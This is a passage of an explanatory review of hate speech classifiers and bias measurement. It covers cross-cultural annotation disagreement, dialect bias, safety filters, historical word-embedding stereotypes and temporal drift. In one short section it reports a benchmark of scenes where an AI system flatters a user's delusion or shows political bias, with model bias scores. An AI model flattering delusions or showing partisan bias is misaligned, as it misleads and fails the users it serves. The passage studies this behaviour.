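Perspective, an American tool, did much better on the Indian sample than on the American one. Hate speech is more common in the Indian sample, and that alone makes a high score easier to reach. Tonneau and colleagues also point to the targets of the hate as an explanation. Religious hatred, mostly of Muslims, makes up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, and research datasets cover religion well. Political hatred is common in the American sample but rare in the datasets. Across the 12 languages and countries, detection was better where the targets in the datasets matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled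 data had no significant effect.

Differing definitions may explain part of the low American score. The *HateDay* guidelines count attacks on political groups as hate speech, but CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, the American benchmarks described earlier, have no political category.

These problems are hard to see in published scores. Averaged over models and places, precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on research datasets and 87.2% on a suite of constructed test sentences. With the best available model for each place, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones.

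### Words the classifier does not know

Nigeria is the only country in the table where a local classifier scored higher than Perspective (30.9 versus 8.6). Nigerian hate speech often targets the Fulani, an ethnic group rarely mentioned in American or British data, and many Nigerians mix English with other languages. But the comparison favors the local classifier, because the *HateDay* guidelines were partly based on the definition and instructions used for its training data. The Nigerian sample also contains only about 60 hateful tweets, so a few correct guesses could change the score considerably.

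Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, cite a 2021 test in which Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. Because the insult is the same, the gap is more likely to come from the classifier's vocabulary than from a difference in norms.

Local meanings can also lead classifiers to flag harmless text. "Paki" is a racial slur in Britain and a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan. The Spanish verb *fregar* can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. A British reader who learned that a post came from Pakistan might well agree that it was harmless, so a classifier needs information about where the text comes from.

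A classifier can need several vocabularies even within one country. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) compared hateful comments in the different languages of Singapore. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, a comment's language had an association of 0.25 with the group it attacked, but only 0.08 with the moral values it appealed to and 0.07 with its emotion. Language models labelled the comments and agreed with one another only moderately, so the contrast between these associations is more trustworthy than any estimate of how much hate there is.

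### Harmless dialect flagged as abuse

Researchers first documented the dialect problem inside the United States. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" mean the same thing in the dialect, but at the time the classifier Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 6% and the second 95%.

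Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two collections of tweets and used a word-based detector to estimate each tweet's dialect. In the first collection, the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. In the second, which had many Venezuelan raters, the classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

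Overall accuracy can be high despite the problem: the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Raters had labelled more than three quarters of that collection offensive, and an even larger share of its tweets in African American English, so a classifier could score well on those tweets by flagging nearly all of them.

The raters' labels were also doubtful. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers, three quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When the workers were shown the likely dialect and told to bear it in mind, the share fell to 33.1%. Some may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced. If the rest did so because they now understood the tweets, they had misread them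 at first, and the classifier had learned to copy such misreadings.

### When people judge the same text differently

Suppose raters in countries A and B label the same 100 posts and disagree on 20 of them. A classifier that matches country A's labels perfectly is wrong on 20% of the posts when judged by country B's labels. More data from country A can't help, because the classifier already matches that country's labels.

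Suppose countries A and B each sort the same 100 posts into two categories and disagree on 20 of them. If a classifier makes ten mistakes by A's labels, its error rate in B depends on which posts it got wrong. If all ten are disputed posts, those answers are correct in B, and the error rate there is 10%. If all ten are posts that both countries label alike, the error rate in B is 30%. Any label the classifier gives a disputed post is wrong in one of the two countries, so a classifier that ignores the country can't average more than 90% accuracy over both.

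In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) measured how often people in different countries agree on which posts are hateful. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 English posts. Of these, 980 came from an existing, mostly American collection, and the team found the other 600 using insults suggested by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five raters from each of those countries and five from the United States labelled every post, and the majority decided each country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. For example, Australian and British raters labelled a post hateful for complaining that Malays, a minority in Singapore, act "holier than thou", but Singaporean raters did not.

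Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) did the same in *Multi3Hate* with 300 memes, translating the captions for raters in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. Both teams also drew random groups of five ratings, ignoring nationality, to see how often two such groups agreed.

| Agreement on labels | CREHate posts | Multi3Hate memes |
|---|---|---|
| Two random groups | 81% | 79% |
| Two countries, on average | 78.8% | 74% |
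| Closest pair | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (United States and Germany) |
| Most distant pair | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (United States and India) |

A classifier that matched Singapore's labels perfectly would be wrong on 26% of the CREHate posts when judged by South Africa's labels. But random groups of raters disagree on 19%, so much of that error comes from differences between individuals. Nationality adds roughly 7 percentage points for this pair of countries and 2 for an average pair. Lee and colleagues recruited raters through different companies in different countries, which could account for some of the gap.

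Averages also hide sharp disagreements between countries on particular topics. American and Chinese raters agreed on only 42% of memes about transgender people, less than the 50% expected from coin tosses. A classifier trained to match American raters on that topic would disagree with Chinese raters more often than it agreed with them.

Annotators can label the same post differently without holding different values. Lee and colleagues coded the reasons for disagreement in 400 posts and attributed 44.3% to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjective judgment. Sarcasm was the most frequent single reason. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries' labels differed. Social norms and sensitivity about minorities made up 53.6% of the reasons, so by this count about half of the disagreement is about what should count as hateful. Another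 31% concerned political history or stereotypes that don't exist in the other country, which is closer to a lack of knowledge than a difference in values. Translation errors accounted for 5.2%, and the remaining 10.3% were ambiguous cases.

### Safety filters and local taboos

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective, the most widely used of these classifiers, and cites falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. Possible replacements include Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, models that screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers, using a definition of harm written as a policy in the prompt. An operator could in principle write a different policy for each country, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition.

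*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as filters on three sets of prompts covering seven Southeast Asian countries. The first set came from existing English benchmarks. Local people wrote the second, which contained safe and unsafe prompts about topics in their own culture. Prompts in the third set asked for content promoting things people should not do in a particular country, such as breaking a taboo. Each prompt had an English version and a local-language version. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, the same kind of measure as in *HateDay*.

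| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B, English | Llama Guard 3 8B, local languages | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 93.9 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Written about local topics | 97.3 | 95.7 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Requests to promote taboo acts | 56.7 | 47.4 | 65.2 | 59.7 |

Both models scored higher on local topics than on the general prompts, so local topics were not difficult in themselves. Changing the language lowered scores by a few points. Scores dropped much more on the taboo requests, even in English.

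That drop is hard to interpret, partly because some of the filters' apparent errors reflect disagreement among local people. Four raters judged each taboo request, and Tasawong and colleagues labelled it "sensitive" when there was no clear majority. For example, some raters considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe and others considered it unsafe. The filters can only label a request "safe" or "harmful", so the team counted sensitive requests as safe, and filters lost points for flagging them. This also made harmful requests a smaller share of the set, which lowers the score that random guessing would reach.

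Developers can retrain the filter instead of rewriting the policy. *TWGuard* (2026) describes retraining one on Taiwanese examples and concludes that current multilingual filters miss local nuances.

### Does it help to name the country?

Large language models are trained on text from all over the world, so naming a country in the question might be enough to make their answers match how people there judge a post. Lee and colleagues tested this with a 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked it whether each CREHate post was hateful, first without naming a country and then with "in Australia", "in Singapore" and so on added to the question. The table shows how often its answers matched each country's label.

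| GPT-4's accuracy (%) | United States | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 80.64 | 79.66 | 78.02 | 78.03 | 74.65 |
| That country named | 80.26 | 79.66 | 77.95 | 77.44 | 73.27 |

Naming a country changed between 6.5% and 8% of the answers. Since accuracy stayed the same or fell, at least as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On posts where all five of a country's raters agreed, GPT-4 matched the Americans 95.25% of the time and the Singaporeans 87.11%, so disagreement among Singaporeans does not explain GPT-4's lower score for Singapore.

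Models still tended to agree most with American raters when the text was in the local language. Bui and colleagues tested five models that read images and text on memes with captions in five languages. With English prompts, the models' answers came closest to the American labels in 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, and the pattern was similar with prompts in the other languages. However, American raters also flagged the fewest memes as hateful, 51% compared with 63% in China, so a model might match their labels best just because it rarely calls anything hateful.

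*Hate Personified* (2024) provides some contrary evidence. It added the sentence "The following statement was made in", followed by one of the same five countries, and compared the answers of GPT-3.5 and the open model Flan-T5 with those of local raters. Agreement improved for some models and cues, and the paper recommends including them. The wording may matter, because this sentence gives the origin of a post, which can clarify an ambiguous word, whereas Lee and colleagues asked how people in a country would judge the post.

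Telling a model more about the rater has not helped much. *Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) used CREHate to test how well models predict individual raters' answers. Adding details such as nationality and religion to the prompt changed one model's accuracy from 57.17% to 56.79%, while adding the rater's earlier labels raised it to 61.47%. The scores match those of Llama 2, a weak model from 2023. GPT-5 reached 71.1% without training on the data, and much smaller models trained on it reached about 76%. The rater profile also added little to Cai and Zafarani's own system, which scored 77.37% with it and 76.20% without it.

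The newest test, *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), covers 12 countries. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short scenes in which an AI system might be stereotyping people, flattering a delusion or showing political bias. Five people per country then judged whether the behaviour was present, partly present or absent. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria found stereotyping in scenes where raters elsewhere saw it only partly or not at all. But the scenes were adapted to each country, so some of the difference may come from the scenes rather than the raters' standards.

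Ayad and colleagues also had four language models judge the same scenes. Gemini 3 Flash matched the local majority 67.7% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. Its weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.631, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.633. Every scene had a local setting, so we can't tell from these figures how much the setting helped. Even with that information, strong models from late 2025 still often differed from the local majority.

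Errors of this size can distort an audit. Ayad and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to score 13 models for political bias on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 in conversations with no stated country and an average of 2.72 in conversations set in the 12 countries. The conversations with no stated country were mostly about the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while many of those set in the 12 countries were about religion or colonial history. Claude may be more even-handed on those subjects, or Gemini may be worse at recognising bias about them. Local raters would have to score the same conversations to find out which explanation is right.

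## How much do stereotypes change over decades?

Stereotypes differ between countries and also change over time within them. The speed of that change determines how long a word list or a gender direction stays usable. Researchers can't give reaction-time tests to people from 1920, so they train embeddings on old books and newspapers. In American books, the words most typical of a group changed quickly during the twentieth century, but the ranking of occupations from most associated with women to most associated with men changed much less.

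### One embedding for each decade

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The text came from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. For each decade, they averaged the vectors of 20 words for men, such as "he", "son" and "uncle", into a vector m, and those of 20 words for women into a vector f. Any adjective or occupation w then gets a score:

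score(w) = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

The score is positive if the word lies closer to the words for women and negative if it lies closer to the words for men. A version with cosines gives w·f − w·m, which equals w·(f − m). This measures where the word falls along the direction from m to f, so f − m plays the same role as the gender direction b in Hard Debias. For gender, scores from the two versions have correlations of 0.994 or more.

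### The adjectives changed

To find out when the portrayal of women changed, Garg and colleagues gave each adjective a score in each decade and correlated the scores for every pair of decades. A higher correlation meant that the two decades were more alike. Neighbouring decades were usually the most alike, but the correlations also fell into two blocks, with a sharp break between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. In a statistical test that compared each step between decades with all the others, this break stood out most clearly (p < 0.0001).

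The date of the break is less certain than this suggests. When the team repeated the analysis with a second algorithm on the same books, the largest break came between the 1970s and the 1980s. When they used the first algorithm but analyzed occupations instead of adjectives, it came between the 1980s and the 1990s. The books did change late in the century, but the timing is too uncertain to tie the change to one event.

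The table shows the five adjectives that leaned most towards women (compared with men) and towards Asian surnames (compared with white ones).

| Group | 1910s | 1950s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring |
| Asian surnames | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

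None of the top ten adjectives for women in the 1910s was still in the top ten in the 1990s. For men, five of the ten remained, including "honorable", "gallant" and "wise". Some of this turnover is noise, since even the 1980s and 1990s lists for women share only four words. The full 1990s list for Asian surnames contains both "passive" and "active".

Tracking a single word can be misleading. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives closest to women in the 1920s, when doctors still used it as a catch-all diagnosis for women, but it had fallen out of the top 100 by the 1990s, while "emotional" had moved closer to women. Yet in the Google News embedding, which was trained on more recent text, "hysterical" ranks fourth for women, ahead of "emotional". A list of stereotypes that dropped "hysterical" on the evidence of 1990s books would have missed a strong association in the news.

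Different parts of a stereotype also change at different speeds. From the 1960s to the 1990s, words for competence such as "intelligent" and "logical" slowly became more associated with women. Garg and colleagues calculated that at this rate the words would be equally associated with women and men shortly after 2020. Words for appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", showed no significant trend. Other associations can shift within a few years. In *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, words for Islam were always closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap widened after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001.

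The choice of seed words limited which groups the team could study. They represented each ethnic group with 20 common surnames. White and Black Americans share many surnames, so the procedure produced almost identical lists for the two groups. The team therefore left Black Americans out of a study of a century of American ethnic stereotypes.

### Occupations kept roughly the same order

Garg and colleagues used the US census as an independent check on the occupation scores, comparing each score with the percentage of women in the occupation minus the percentage of men. A single straight line fitted to all nine decades accounted for 23.6% of the variation in the scores. Adding a separate term for each decade raised this only to 29.8%. They conclude that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade.

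Their own figures don't support a claim that strong. They also fitted a separate line for each decade, and the table shows the average scores that follow from five of these lines.

| Decade | Occupation with only men | Half women | Only women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | −0.066 | −0.042 | −0.018 |
| 1930s | −0.060 | −0.031 | −0.002 |
| 1950s | −0.073 | −0.049 | −0.024 |
| 1970s | −0.052 | −0.034 | −0.016 |
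| 1990s | −0.044 | −0.028 | −0.013 |

The score rises with an occupation's share of women in every decade, but the average score for a given share shifts over time. An evenly split occupation averaged −0.049 in the 1950s, which is lower than the average for an occupation with no women in the 1990s. A fixed threshold for "too male" would therefore have gone out of date. Part of the shift may be technical, because the score can also depend on how tightly the words for each gender cluster together.

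The order of the occupations was more stable than the level of their scores. Scores for the 1910s correlated at 0.79 with those for the 1920s and at 0.72 with those for the 1990s. The correlation was therefore only slightly lower across eighty years than across ten, so much of the difference between decades must be noise. "Nurse" leaned most towards women in all nine decades.

### Does a direction age more slowly than a list?

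These results suggest that a gender direction may stay valid longer than a list of gender stereotypes, though Garg and colleagues did not compare the two.

A test based on a fixed list of stereotypes could mistake a shift in bias from one word to another for a fall in bias. Suppose that "hysterical" leans 0.5 towards women in 1920 and 0.1 in 1990, while "emotional" goes from 0.1 to 0.5. A test that includes only "hysterical" would show that bias had fallen by four fifths, although the average for the two words is 0.3 in both years. Projection needs no list of stereotypes because it removes whatever lean a word has, so it would work on "hysterical" in 1920 and "emotional" in 1990 alike. It does need seed words, but "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" meant much the same in both years. A list also misses ordinary words that become insults after it is written, such as "snowflake", one of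 19 examples collected by Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*.

The method for finding the direction seems to carry over between decades, but the direction itself may not. Garg and colleagues recalculated m and f from each decade's books. They never removed a 1910s direction from a 1990s embedding, which would test whether the old direction works on newer text. That test would require aligning the two embeddings first, because separately trained embeddings don't share a coordinate system.

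Top-ten lists also exaggerate how much stereotypes change, because a small shift in score can push a word off the list. Across all the adjectives, the second algorithm's scores for the 1910s and the 1990s have a correlation of 0.76. A longer list with a score for each word might therefore go out of date much more slowly than a short one.

The inference is weaker for race because the seed words can become outdated. Names for ethnic groups go out of use or change meaning more easily than pronouns do.

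### Two centuries of changing words

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, covered a longer period and more groups. They used embeddings of English-language Google Books, about 850 billion words published from 1800 to 1999, to study 14 groups defined by gender, race or nationality, age, weight and wealth. Because they represented the groups with labels instead of surnames, they could include Black people. But "black" is also a colour, and the embedding has one vector for both meanings. They report that adding or dropping a single label made little difference.

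The researchers derived the stereotypes from the data instead of choosing them in advance. For each decade, they calculated the average cosine between each of about 600 traits and a group's labels, then subtracted the same figure for a comparison group (men when the group was women, for example). They treated the ten traits with the largest differences as the group's stereotype for that decade. On average, only 34% of the top ten traits were still in the top ten a decade later, and 48% of the top 50 were still in the top 50.

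To measure tone, the team averaged present-day ratings of the ten traits, on a scale from −4 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). Nine of the 14 groups showed no significant trend in tone over the two centuries. The traits closest to Black people included "lonely" and "deceitful" in the 1800s and "untidy" and "devious" in the 1950s, so the words changed but stayed unfavourable. Fat people were one of the exceptions, as their traits went from "brave" and "merry" to "antisocial" and "inept".

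The tone results have two weaknesses. With only 20 noisy data points per group, a real but gradual trend could easily fail to reach statistical significance. And today's readers may interpret a word like "sensual" differently from readers in 1800.

Charlesworth and colleagues also compared decades using all of the roughly 400 available traits, which avoids the instability of short lists. The table shows how closely a group's associations in the first decade of the nineteenth century matched those in later decades.

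| Group | Correlation with the 1810s | With the 1900s | With the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Poor people | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Black people | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Asian people | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic people | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Native Americans | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Associations with women lasted longest, and those with ethnic groups changed most. For Native Americans, noise probably explains part of the low correlation, since it was already only 0.67 after one decade. Noise can't explain the result for Hispanic people, where the correlation started at 0.83 and fell to 0.31. A definition of racial bias may therefore need revision more often than one of gender bias.

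The figures for women and men need some caution, though, because they measure how close a trait is to one group, not which group it is closer to. The scores for men and women correlated at 0.94 in the 1990s, so much of what stayed stable was common to both genders. A gender direction depends instead on the difference between them.

### Does the hostility itself fade?

The stable tone for most of the 14 groups could hide a general decline in prejudice, because some of those groups, such as rich people, are favoured. Researchers have since followed 58 stigmatised groups, from homeless people to smokers, through English-language books from 1900 to 2000. They measured how close each trait associated with a group lay to clearly positive and clearly negative words in the same decade's text, rather than applying today's ratings to old words. The average tone across the groups became only slightly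 more negative, and the researchers found no meaningful change for 33 of the 58.

However, the way the groups were chosen makes a finding of persistence more likely. The 58 groups come from a modern list of stigmatised identities, which would leave out any group that was despised in 1900 but accepted by the time the list was compiled. It would still include groups that became stigmatised in between, such as smokers, whose associations became more negative. The result shows that hostility towards groups stigmatised today is mostly old, but it is weaker evidence on whether societies have become more tolerant overall.

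Another analysis of 72 groups, from 1900 to 2015, used newspapers and web pages as well as books. Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023) reports that this analysis also found that the words changed more than their underlying meaning. Stereotypes about bodies, such as those of fat or disabled people, changed less than stereotypes about race, age or sexuality. One suggested reason is that different publications described bodies in similar terms, so readers rarely saw a competing view.

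This suggests that anyone maintaining a bias test will need to replace its individual words long before its list of targeted groups. The result for fat people is a reason not to assume that a group's treatment stays the same.

### What published text shows about attitudes

Books are an imperfect record of what people believed. Charlesworth and colleagues point out that most of the writers came from a privileged class in Western countries. A new attitude also takes time to reach print, reprints repeat old attitudes, and a history written in 1980 may describe the views of 1800.

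Surveys provide a partial check on embedding scores. Garg and colleagues compared their scores with ratings of how typical 230 adjectives were of men or women, collected in 1977 and 1990. The ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the scores. For stereotypes of Chinese people, they used surveys of Princeton students from 1933 to 1969. Changes in the students' answers accounted for 47% of the variation in how the embedding scores changed, but for only 12 traits.

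In Japanese text, some gender associations changed direction around the time of major reforms. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained a word embedding for each year from 1900 to 1998. Words for the home showed no significant change in their association with women. Words for work and politics moved away from women before 1945 and towards them afterwards, when Japanese women gained the vote and a constitutional guarantee of equality. Over the century, a list of gender stereotypes would have needed revision for work and politics but not for the home.

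The Japanese scores for 18 occupations correlated with women's share of those jobs at only 0.364, so they reflect employment loosely. The collection also contains only out-of-copyright works, and the amount of text drops sharply after about 1970. The postwar trend is therefore based partly on a small and possibly unusual selection of books and magazines.

In Kenya, text and attitudes moved in opposite directions. For *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years* (2021), Pair, Vicas and colleagues trained embeddings on text from 1998 to 2019 in the *Daily Nation*, the country's most widely read newspaper. Words such as "minister", "governor" and "boss" were more strongly associated with men throughout, but less so over time. The change closely followed women's growing share of seats in parliament, with a correlation of 0.89. However, the correlation is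 based on seven three-year periods in which both series were generally rising, so it would probably have been high even if the two were unrelated.

Over roughly the same years, Afrobarometer surveyed Kenyans on whether men make better political leaders than women. The share who strongly agreed went up among both women and men. Among men with only informal schooling, it rose from 18.8% in 2005 to 47.5% in 2016.

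Pair and colleagues suggest that the embeddings reflected actual political representation rather than public attitudes. That makes sense, because a newspaper that reports on a female governor has to put "she" near "governor", whatever its readers think of her. Its readers may also differ from the people surveyed. The team tried to measure the newspaper's own attitude by scoring the sentences around politicians' names, and found that coverage of women was becoming more negative relative to coverage of men. But the scoring model matched human labels on only 59% of sentences, and a stronger model found no significant difference between the trends for women and men.

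A language model trained on the *Daily Nation* would learn the newspaper's associations, so the embedding is good evidence about bias in such a model. But it does little to show that Kenyans had become more willing to elect women, and the survey suggests they had not.

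## How quickly do hate speech classifiers go out of date?

A hate speech classifier can lose accuracy within months, whereas stereotypes in books shift over decades. Language, topics and norms keep changing after the training data was collected, so newer text resembles that data less and less, which is called temporal drift. Its speed varies widely. Chinese posts about sexism hardly became harder to classify over eight years, while a German newspaper's classifier got much worse in March 2020 alone. Some declines are also smaller than the published figures suggest, because the share of hateful posts in the test data changed too.

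### New text or new rules

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, describe drift in terms of probabilities. If x is a comment and y is its label, hateful or harmless, then

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes which comments people write, and p(y | x) is the probability that a given comment gets a given label. In virtual drift only p(x) changes, for instance when people start writing about a pandemic and insult virologists instead of politicians. In real drift p(y | x) changes, so the same comment gets a different label, perhaps because a newspaper has tightened its rules.

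Real drift can happen without a change in norms. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. A moderator who rejects "you gammon" today may be applying the same standard as ten years ago to a word whose meaning has changed.

Either kind of drift can be gradual, as when slang comes and goes, or abrupt, as after a major news event.

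### How the standard test works

To measure how quickly a classifier goes out of date, researchers train it on one period and test it on others. *Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) calls the distance between the two periods the temporal gap, so training on 2015 and testing on 2018 gives a gap of +3 years. The baseline is a gap of 0, which means testing on unseen posts from the training year. Everything else should stay the same, including the source of the posts, the topics, the labelling instructions and the share of each label. In the paper's tests, none of which involved hate speech, accuracy fell as the gap grew, but less for book reviews than for social media.

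Most studies report the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on how common hateful posts are, which makes it risky for comparisons over time. Suppose a classifier always catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 50 of 100 posts are hateful, its F1 is 0.84. If 30 are hateful, its F1 drops to 0.79, although its error rates on hateful and harmless posts haven't changed. The F1 for harmless posts, calculated by treating harmless as the class to detect, rises from 0.86 to 0.91.

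### Why the rate of decline varies

In an early study, published in 2020, researchers from a project monitoring hatred of immigrants on Italian Twitter trained two classifiers on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on monthly samples from September 2018 to February 2019. Justen and colleagues report that over those six months, F1 fell by 0.227 for an Italian version of BERT and by 0.284 for a simpler classifier. The topics changed quickly, from a global migration pact in late 2018 to a rescue ship that Italy kept out of its ports in January 2019. But the share of tweets labelled hateful also fell, which by itself lowers F1.

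Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, avoided that problem by keeping the share of abusive posts constant. They split each of five datasets in two ways. The random split puts posts from all dates in both the training and test sets. The chronological split uses the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 15% for testing. The table shows F1 in per cent for classifiers based on BERT or its successor RoBERTa.

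| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian, hatred of immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| English, abuse in general | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |

The Chinese dataset covers the longest period but shows almost no decline. Jin and colleagues suggest that a dataset limited to sexism covers fewer topics and so changes less. The English dataset with the biggest drop combines sexism and racism, so part of its drop could come from a change in the proportion of each over time.

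The drop seems to come from the age of the training posts. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a chatbot model they did not train on these datasets. On the sexism and racism data, it scored 7 points higher on the newest posts than on the random sample, so the newest posts were not inherently harder to classify.

### A German newspaper before and during the pandemic

Justen and colleagues had 256,173 comments that readers sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, including 16,850 that moderators rejected. They trained one classifier on comments from the first year and a second, the control, on equally many comments from the whole period. They tested both on the same new comments from the last eight months. A month of comments that are hard to classify should lower both scores, so the gap between them is the better measure of how much older training data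 hurts performance.

| Month | F1, whole period | F1, first year only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

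The first-year classifier lost 0.182 between November and June, but the control lost 0.121, so only about a third of the fall is clearly due to older training data. The true share may be higher, because two thirds of the control's training comments also dated from before November. The drift looks abrupt. The gap between the two classifiers was smaller in January than in November, then nearly tripled in March, when words such as "corona" and "Maskenpflicht" (compulsory masks) became common.

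In a second experiment, the team divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on blocks later than the training block but hardly at all on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest this is because newer comments still contain the vocabulary of older stories. I think the difference also makes new vocabulary a likelier cause of the drop than a change in the moderators' standards. If their standards had changed, a classifier trained on their later decisions should have made more mistakes on earlier comments too.

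These classifiers were also unusually vulnerable to new words. They relied on the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so any other word had no effect on the result. A model like BERT can at least use context to estimate an unfamiliar word's meaning.

### Twenty models on posts from 2017 to 2022

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset. In most models, F1 fell for hateful posts and rose for harmless ones between 2017 and 2022. They argue that models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones.

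A simpler explanation may be that the share of harmless posts grew. FLAN-T5-small never labelled any post hateful, so its F1 on harmless posts is 2q/(1 + q), where q is their share of all posts. That F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so q must have risen from about 50% to about 71%.

Once q is known, the two F1 scores give how often a model was right. If a model gets a share E of all posts wrong and has an F1 of a on hateful posts, the hateful posts it correctly flags are a share aE/(2(1 − a)) of all posts. The same formula gives the share of harmless posts that it correctly passes, and these two shares and E must add up to 1. The last two columns of the table show the approximate results, with 2017 first and 2022 second in each cell.

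| Model | F1, hateful | F1, harmless | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 0.74, 0.74 | 80%, 81% | 30%, 36% |
| Perspective API | 0.49, 0.44 | 0.72, 0.84 | 35%, 34% | 7%, 8% |
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 0.55, 0.63 | 48%, 49% | 43%, 44% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.72, 0.50 | 0.66, 0.65 | 78%, 70% | 40%, 45% |

mT0-large, the open multilingual model that Di Bonaventura and colleagues use to illustrate the trend, caught almost the same share of hateful posts in both years. FLAN-T5-large did get worse, and GPT-4o raised more false alarms. So there was some real decline, but much less than the F1 scores suggest. The 2017 figures are rough, because the published scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts for that year.

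The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of outdated training data. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so a lack of recent text can't explain its result.

Standard benchmarks poorly predicted how well models performed on these posts. The ranking of the 20 models by average yearly F1 correlated at −0.15 to −0.28 with their rankings on four hate speech benchmarks. With so few models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

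### Newly coined words

In a separate test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of Reddit sentences with the same meaning, where one sentence in each pair contains a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". GPT-3.5 changed its answer for 14.9% of the pairs, GPT-4o for 9.4% and Perspective for 2.9%. Six of the 20 models did so for more than 10%. Ordinary synonyms can also change a model's answer, so these rates would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for familiar synonyms.

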